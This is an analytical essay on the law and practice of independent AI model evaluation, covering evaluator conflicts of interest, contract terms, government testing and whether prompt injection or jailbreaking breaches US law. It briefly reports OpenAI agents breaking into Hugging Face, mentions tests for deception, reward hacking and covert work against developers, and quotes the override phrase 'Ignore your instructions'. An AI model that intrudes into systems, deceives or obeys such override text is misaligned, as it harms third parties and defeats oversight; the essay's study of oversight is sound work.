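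Policy papers can have larger gaps in disclosure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises a 2024 AI policy proposal for not disclosing the commercial affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. Disclosure would have let readers take these interests into account, though it would not have removed them.

The European Union has stricter rules for its scientific panel, a group of up to 60 experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. Article 68 of the AI Act requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests. The AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

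Current employees of OpenAI clearly can't serve on the panel. The Act doesn't say whether past work counts or how long ago it must have ended. If the Commission excluded everyone who had ever tested a model for a developer, it would lose many of the people who know how to test models, but if it ignored past work, a long-term adviser could join the panel soon after leaving a company. The public declarations at least let outsiders see which past ties the Commission has accepted.

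### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Straight Arrow News's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Trump administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post for a similar account, in which the White House had only just realised that Burns had worked at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring process. The department told her only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

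Burns would have had a real conflict of interest, since he would have overseen tests of models made by his former employer, Anthropic. Existing federal ethics rules bar officials from taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest. For a year after leaving an employer, officials should also generally stay out of specific matters involving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Burns could have sold any shares he held and left Anthropic's tests to a deputy. Recusal would have seriously limited the head of a testing centre, because there are so few frontier developers, but CAISI would have kept his expertise for the rest of its work.

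None of the three reports mentions that anyone considered this. Anthropic was also in open conflict with the administration after refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, so the removal may have had more to do with hostility to Anthropic than with concern about ties to developers in general. Burns left too soon to make decisions that could show whether he was biased.

His replacement, Fall, resigned after three months, although a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. It therefore matters whether officials are independent of the government of the day as well as of developers.

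### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

In an open letter of October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who prioritise safety to leave frontier developers. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has.

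Bengio writes that he played down warnings about AI for years because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. This is direct testimony of bias, but he was a university professor attached to his own research, so cutting ties with companies would not have removed the bias. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues at Anthropic who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to do their own part safely. They could still believe that the race might get out of control, so accepting it is not cultural capture in Kwak's sense.

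The letter addresses employees, who have much larger stakes than an outside lawyer. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026) notes that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its staff millionaires. Bengio also has a stake, because he is recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

If many safety-minded employees left AI developers, they could speak more freely, and some would strengthen outside scrutiny. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluator METR (Benton 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). But outside lawyers who advise developers would then work mainly with the people who stayed, and would hear fewer objections from inside. The case for leaving is therefore weaker for a legal adviser who can publish criticism than for an engineer whose work speeds up a launch.

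### Evidence that would show bias

Medical researchers look for this kind of bias by comparing studies that drug companies paid for with studies that they did not. A 2017 Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often. Researchers could make a similar comparison in legal scholarship by looking at proposals that clearly help or hurt developers, such as allowing evaluators to publish findings without the developer's consent. They could remove the authors' names from articles and have readers classify the position each one takes.

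To test for bias, researchers would need to compare the same scholars' views before and after they worked with a developer. If the scholars already favoured the developer's position, either the company chose them for that reason or they sought out the work because of it. If their views shifted later, the cause could be bias or learning. Learning is more likely if the scholars can point to facts others can check, and if their views also moved against the developer on some issues. Scholars who applied to test a model but were turned down would make a useful comparison group.

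Few lawyers have red-teamed frontier models, so such a study might be too small to settle much. Researchers could also trace the wording of laws. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did something similar in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which compared almost 1,700 public comments with changes to American federal rules and found that business comments had influenced the final text. A good place to start for AI would be the proposal by Kolt and colleagues, which pairs disclosure of test results with a shield from liability. If legislators adopted the shield but dropped the disclosure, researchers could check who had asked for the change.

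## Access by agreement with the developer

Most outsiders who have had deep access to a frontier model got it through a contract with the developer. AI companies now present outside evaluators as a way to make progress safely without slowing down, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The case for relying on contracts is that they are quick, protect secrets and can give outsiders more access to a company than any statute yet has.

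Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026, and by 15 October it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. By comparison, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. A contract can limit a training record to a few named people, while publishing it would reveal it to every competitor at once.

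A contract can cover whatever the two sides agree on, including source code, partly trained models and conversations with engineers. Legislators have to describe in advance what a developer must show, and a reluctant company can read that description narrowly. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can show evaluators things that outsiders would not have known to ask for.

All of this depends on the developer being willing. A developer with something to hide can refuse, or choose an evaluator who will accept weak terms.

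### The clauses of an agreement

Few evaluators publish their contracts, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes the main terms of one. Some Transluce staff are due to start working inside OpenAI in early December 2026.

The scope clause determines what an evaluator examines. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task. An evaluator who found a different problem, such as poor security, might have no right to investigate it.

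The pilot lasts six weeks. Time matters because evaluators may have far more material than they can read. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which in their own view had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

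Under another clause, OpenAI gives Transluce access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and lets it read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Transluce can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

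Confidentiality clauses restrict what evaluators may reveal and often who may do the work. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Evaluators also have their own rules for handling information. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work.

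An evaluator with the right to publish may still have to accept a redaction clause, which lets the developer remove certain material before publication. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report. It could tell the public only if a released model had the same problem.

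Disputes go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee. Transluce lists no outside arbitrator.

A termination clause would specify who can end the work early and with how much notice. Transluce's published terms don't include one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions that METR offered participants a "silent exit" in a pilot with four developers in early 2026. The name suggests that a company could withdraw without public notice, which would make it easier to recruit companies but would hide from readers which ones had withdrawn.

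### Anthropic's three tiers

The terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026 show how these clauses can vary even within one company. It is building three tiers of outside evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
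| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier.

The six METR employees can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

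Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. Suppose METR writes that a change in training made a model more deceptive, and Anthropic removes the description of the change. METR can say publicly that Anthropic removed something, describe it in general terms, and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, but it can't reveal the redacted text. METR has no announced way to overrule Anthropic and restore the passage.

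Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the legal position, because American bank examiners have statutory powers and a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. METR is freer to publish its findings, since bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential.

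METR's record suggests that an evaluator working by agreement with a developer can still criticise it. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey too small and too crudely worded to show much about the overall risk. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

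Redaction had a greater effect on another report that METR published the same day, about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. In response, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

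For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company, and is much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have begun under different terms. The redactions matter more than they would for a simple finding, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might interpret that evidence differently, but they can't examine it.

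### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers often accept such a delay, because publishing an unfixed fault can help attackers.

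OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. The subject and limits of the work differ for each organisation:

| Evaluator | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | It may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised |
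| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

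METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but they have not yet agreed on the scope. Goodfire is the least auditor-like of the four, because OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. But it will also publish what it learns.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to code, training data and models saved at various points in training. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is valuable, but Apollo would struggle to prove a breach, since an unfavourable document will often also contain a trade secret.

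The greatest difference from METR's position at Anthropic is in conversations with staff. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots and that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

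Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was down for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer can misremember or misunderstand, but it is least useful when an employee reports something that left no written trace.

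In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but argues that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company would share what it learns to help establish good practice. OpenAI also says that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. These answers are fair for a pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce already plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. But they don't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September if OpenAI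 was not ready to provide it.

### Testing by government institutes

Governments have also tested models mainly by agreement. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. Its first published evaluation, done with its British counterpart in November 2024, covered an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and obtained answers the model should have withheld. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 assessments.

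Developers have their own reasons to take part. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* presents the company's voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes as part of making its systems more secure. A company that has worked with government testers can also cite that work when one of its models causes alarm.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first, although it had given access to similar American bodies. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

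Unnamed sources told Politico that later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company answered when ITPro sought confirmation for its article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies".

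That explanation doesn't fit everything de Zoete reported, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American officials may have tested that model first and then let OpenAI share it. The reported request was about who tests first, so it may have delayed British testing rather than prevented it. But a delay can defeat the purpose of a pre-release test if the developer releases the model in the meantime. The institute said it continued to work closely with both companies and the US government.

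The episode matters beyond Britain because the developers may have been willing to give access. If Politico's sources are right, a third party's request was enough to interrupt a long-standing arrangement, and the British institute did not publicly invoke any contractual remedy.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

A contract with an evaluator commits a developer only to that evaluator. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further, because several developers made a common pledge to the US government. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

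Two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, describe what they agreed to slightly differently. Anthropic says companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls and presents its four agreements as support for that commitment.

Under Anthropic's wording, a developer could keep its promise by doing very little. An evaluator in Anthropic's own first tier, who conducts a narrow review and needs permission to publish, is arguably still a partner. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's claim to be meeting the Accord is plausible, but he doesn't think OpenAI has met Altman's more demanding pledge.

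The Accord would probably be hard to enforce in court. An agency can't fine a company for breaking a pledge unless the company also broke a law. A court could treat the Accord as a contract only if the parties meant to be legally bound and the terms were definite enough to enforce, and the Accord's phrase "partner with" is vague. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might cover a developer that advertised independent audits and never arranged any. That power would be much harder to use against a developer that arranged weak audits.

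The government can still apply pressure without going to court. It buys AI systems, controls exports and, as the British case suggests, can influence developers by asking. But such pressure depends on what the administration in office wants, and the reported order that CAISI stop publishing its findings suggests that the administration may not want stronger outside testing.

### Access that a developer can narrow or withdraw

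Critics of relying on contracts argue that a developer can withdraw the access it grants. Apollo's pilot became an example within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

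The published terms allow both readings. Apollo announced that it would examine training, evaluations and internal use, but its access was limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI and Apollo could honestly disagree about whether they had agreed to something narrow or something broader. Under a public law, a regulator or a court would decide such a question, but here OpenAI controls the access and is also a party to the disagreement. Apollo's main protection is its right to describe the limits on its access publicly, and Meinke was able to complain while the pilot was still under way.

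In October, shortly before Anthropic announced its tiers, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because of concerns about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as they went on, and the terms METR obtained, which included no veto, are consistent with this. Another said that the information companies most want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. For example, how a company trains its models is valuable to competitors and may also explain why a model deceives its users.

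METR probably had a stronger bargaining position than most evaluators would have, since few organisations have its expertise and Anthropic had already publicly promised outside assessment. Even so, METR acknowledges in its account of the early 2026 pilot that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the process, including the silent exit, and made it slower to object to redactions. METR gave participants a week's notice before publication but did not ask for their approval.

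Company employees who talk to evaluators are more exposed. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. All three have since argued that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

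If the three broke confidentiality rules, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss them, and dismissed employees may judge their former employer harshly. But even justified dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. An engineer who is unsure whether an answer would breach company policy now has a strong reason to say nothing, and the evaluator may never learn that there was something to ask about.

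Developers reply that some control is unavoidable, because they have to know who is reading their code and a leak could help a competitor or a hostile government. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how a contract can partly reconcile secrecy with outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including the passages hidden from the public, and METR reviewed both the company's argument and its redactions.

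In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help most with the problem that the dismissals raise, if the company could not find out who said what. A developer could still refuse these terms, so some proposed laws would require outside audits whether or not the developer agrees.

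## Whether testing a model without permission is lawful

An outsider who can't get a testing contract with a developer, or who dislikes the terms offered, can still test any model that the public can use. Suppose a university researcher pays for an ordinary chatbot account and, without the developer's knowledge, tries to get answers that the developer meant to block. The terms of service forbid this. In the United States the test is probably not a crime, though no court has settled the point. It probably does breach the researcher's contract as a user, and the developer can close the account without going to court.

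The legal risk rises steeply if the researcher extracts other people's data, disrupts the service, accesses a third party's computers or produces sexual images of children.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984 and later widened. Under section 1030(a)(2)(C), a person commits an offence by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtaining information. The computer must be "protected", a term courts apply to practically any computer connected to the internet. Victims can also sue, but usually only if they have lost at least $5,000.

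Someone who logs in with a stolen password acts without authorization, because she has no permission to use the computer at all. Someone who may use the computer exceeds authorized access if she obtains information in it that she isn't entitled to obtain. Courts long disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service amounted to exceeding authorized access. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted four federal appeals courts that read the phrase broadly and three that read it narrowly, so the same test could be a crime in Texas but not in California.

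Three cases have since made the narrow reading much stronger:

- In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to find out whether the sites discriminated. The sites' terms forbade fake profiles. A federal judge in Washington held that breaking such terms on a public website would not violate the CFAA. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the facts are close to those of a researcher who tests a chatbot for bias.
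- In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police officer had searched a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database and had only misused it. The Court called its test "gates-up-or-down": a user either can or can't access a computer, and either can or can't access particular areas within it, such as files, folders or databases.
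- In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court in California concluded that a company probably did not act without authorization when it collected public LinkedIn profiles, even though LinkedIn had told it to stop. This helps chatbot testers less than it might seem to, because the court relied on the fact that anyone could see the profiles without a password, and many chatbots require an account.

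*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) interprets *Van Buren* to mean that people who have some access to a system don't face CFAA liability for using it in ways its owner dislikes. But in a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can put an area of a system off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too. It also had no reason to consider what counts as an "area" of an AI model.

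### Two readings of prompt injection

Prompt injection means giving a model inputs crafted to make it disregard its instructions. Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that it violates the CFAA. His argument, as Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, sets it out, runs roughly as follows:

1. Under *Van Buren*, a user lacks authorization if a technological gate stands in the way.
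2. A chatbot's content restrictions are such a gate, because code determines which content is permissible.
3. A user who carefully crafts an input to get past the restrictions does so intentionally.
4. The forbidden answer is information obtained from a protected computer, even if the model generated it on the spot.

Kilovaty compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input makes a database do something that its code normally blocks. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, considers SQL injection illegal. In 2024 Kilovaty described prompt injection as access without authorization. In *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), he instead describes it as access in excess of authorization, which better fits a user with a valid account. He wants prosecutors to pursue only a limited set of harmful and dangerous cases.

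Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, agree with much of this. They accept that an online model is a protected computer and that courts interpret "obtaining information" broadly. They add that good intentions are no defence, since the Act asks only whether the person meant to access the computer. But they find that the answer varies with what the tester does:

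| What the tester does | Unlawful access to information | Unlawful damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains information from a model without any permission to use it | Almost certainly | Unlikely |
| Obtains information through a valid account | Unclear | Unlikely |
| Disrupts the service or changes what other users receive | Unclear, and only if the tester also obtains information | Plausible |
| Affects the model through another user's innocent actions | Less likely, because the other user does the accessing | Unclear, because intent is hard to show |

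The difference between the last two columns matters because the CFAA separately makes it an offence to intentionally cause damage by knowingly sending a program, information, code or command. This applies even to people with permission to use the computer. Courts generally don't treat the disclosure of information as damage, but they do count a temporary disruption. In one case, a union's flood of calls and emails to a company counted as damage. A researcher who reads a chatbot's answers therefore runs much less risk under this provision than one who overloads it.

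Kilovaty disagrees with Albert and colleagues about the second premise. Kilovaty treats a content restriction as a gate in itself. Albert and colleagues ask whether getting past it takes the user into a different area of the computer, and they find support in *Van Buren* for both answers. Some passages describe a person "entering" a forbidden area. On that view, a tester who types into the ordinary input box has not entered one. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages refer only to obtaining information located in an off-limits area, which might cover the thief.

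The narrower view fits most red-teaming better. If a model writes a new insulting joke, the joke was not in any file, folder or database before the tester asked for it, so it is hard to say which closed area it came from. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) considers it a stretch to call such prompting hacking, because the user only asks questions that the model turns out to answer. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

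Kilovaty's comparison with databases is stronger for information that already exists and that the developer meant to keep private, such as the developer's hidden instructions to the model or personal details the model memorised in training. A researcher who extracts these takes a greater legal risk than one who checks whether a chatbot gives biased advice. Albert and colleagues suggest that treating a model as one big database would widen liability, but this is doubtful because a database without separate areas has no area that is off limits.

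Kilovaty himself sees a problem with the second premise. Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and only getting past a real barrier is a crime. Nobody knows how well a filter has to work before a court would call it a real barrier. If ordinary users get past it by accident, it probably isn't one.

A tester could also raise a free-speech defence. Albert and colleagues think a court would hesitate to find that a plain English sentence such as "Ignore your instructions" is an unlawful command, because such a finding could restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. But a court might treat the sentence like computer code, which gets weaker protection because of what it does.

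### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A chatbot is partly a copyrighted program, so researchers feared that getting past its safeguards might count as circumvention. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private gain, so the main risk for an academic is a lawsuit.

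Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, the Librarian refused petitioners an exemption for research on bias and other failures in generative AI. Levy reports in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, found that the researchers' problems came from the platforms' control over their own services and not from copyright law, so an exemption would not help. For example, a platform could still close a researcher's account.

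Perlmutter acknowledged the importance of the research, and a Copyright Office official quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* explained that refusing the exemption was not a policy judgment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the reasoning, because the Office indicated that common ways of testing AI may not violate section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that supported the petition, had asked for that clarification. The clarification is useful in an argument before a judge, but unlike an exemption, it doesn't protect anyone from being sued.

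The reasoning is sound for most tests. A safeguard against dangerous answers controls what a chatbot writes, not access to the model's software, which stays on the developer's servers even if the test succeeds.

The next round is under way, and any new exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that the Office has sorted the proposals into ten classes and that the first comments are due on 7 December 2026. This summary mentions device repair but not AI research, so it doesn't show that anyone has reopened the question.

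The U.S. Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, to which opponents objected. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists an exemption for good-faith security research among those up for renewal. But that exemption covers security flaws, not bias, and it requires the researcher either to work on a lawfully acquired device or to have permission from the computer's owner. It therefore doesn't protect someone who tests a chatbot on the developer's servers without permission.

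Companies have begun to use section 1201 against firms that collect data from websites. Stoltz (2026) argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that Reddit's suit against the search companies SerpApi and Perplexity threatens research that relies on public web data. In July 2026, a judge dismissed a similar suit by Google but allowed Google to refile it, according to *dmca 1201* (Masnick and Dark Helmet). Both suits target businesses, and neither concerns testing a model.

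### Terms of service and closed accounts

Developers' terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the service, and a researcher who accepts the terms and then does either has probably broken a contract. *Van Buren* doesn't change this, because it concerns only the CFAA. After hiQ's success in the appeals court, a lower court held that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

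A developer would find it harder to win much money from an academic. It generally has to prove a financial loss, and a few hundred prompts on a paid account cost it very little. The published findings may do more damage, but courts are wary of awarding contract damages for true criticism. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts for reports on hate speech. The judge concluded that X wanted to punish the group for what it had published. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* also casts doubt on whether developers can enforce many of their terms, partly because copyright protects little of what a model produces.

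Closing a researcher's account is cheaper and faster than suing. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether the generator reproduced scenes from films. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising. A researcher who loses an account during a study may be unable to repeat the tests or check whether the developer has fixed a fault.

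A ban can also make the CFAA relevant again. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that a company acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. If a banned researcher opens a second account under another name, she may therefore violate the CFAA even though her use of the first account did not. She no longer has general permission to use the service, so the debate about areas of the model would not help her.

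### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harming anyone, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. The Department also generally won't charge people with exceeding authorized access merely because they broke terms of service.

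The policy greatly reduces the risk of a federal prosecution for a careful researcher, but much of the law lies outside it:

- It doesn't stop a developer from suing under the CFAA or for breach of contract.
- It doesn't bind state prosecutors. California, for example, has a computer crime law very similar to the CFAA.
- It may not cover research on bias or defamation, which isn't strictly about security.
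- The Department can change it at any time, as Albert and colleagues point out.

The states have not filled the gap either. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten frontier AI bills from seven states, including four bills that have become law. None creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbor. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, worries that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a security professional's ambiguous request without asking whether she has permission to test the system.

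Disclose.io labels this an inference, and developers refused such requests before the laws existed. Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's wording as a model because that statute defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization. Under that definition, a developer does not have to plan for an authorized test as a risk, but may still refuse to help with one.

Companies can fill part of the gap with their own promises. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, describes one voluntary scheme, which can't bind a developer that doesn't adopt it.

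### Child sexual abuse imagery

The law is harshest on testing whether an image generator can produce sexual images of children, a test many people most want done. The tester has to ask the model for such images, and if it produces one, the tester has an illegal image.

American federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess child sexual abuse imagery, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child or that depict an identifiable one. The law has no exception for research and punishes attempts, so a tester might break it even if the model refuses the request. A narrow defence protects people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. A tester who accidentally produces one image might use that defence, but a testing programme that deliberately tries to produce them can't rely on it.

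Constitutional law limits these statutes slightly. The Supreme Court has held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes, unless it involves real children. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on this principle to dismiss a possession charge over AI-generated images, and the government appealed. The principle offers little protection to a company or university, because it covers only private possession at home, not making or sharing the images.

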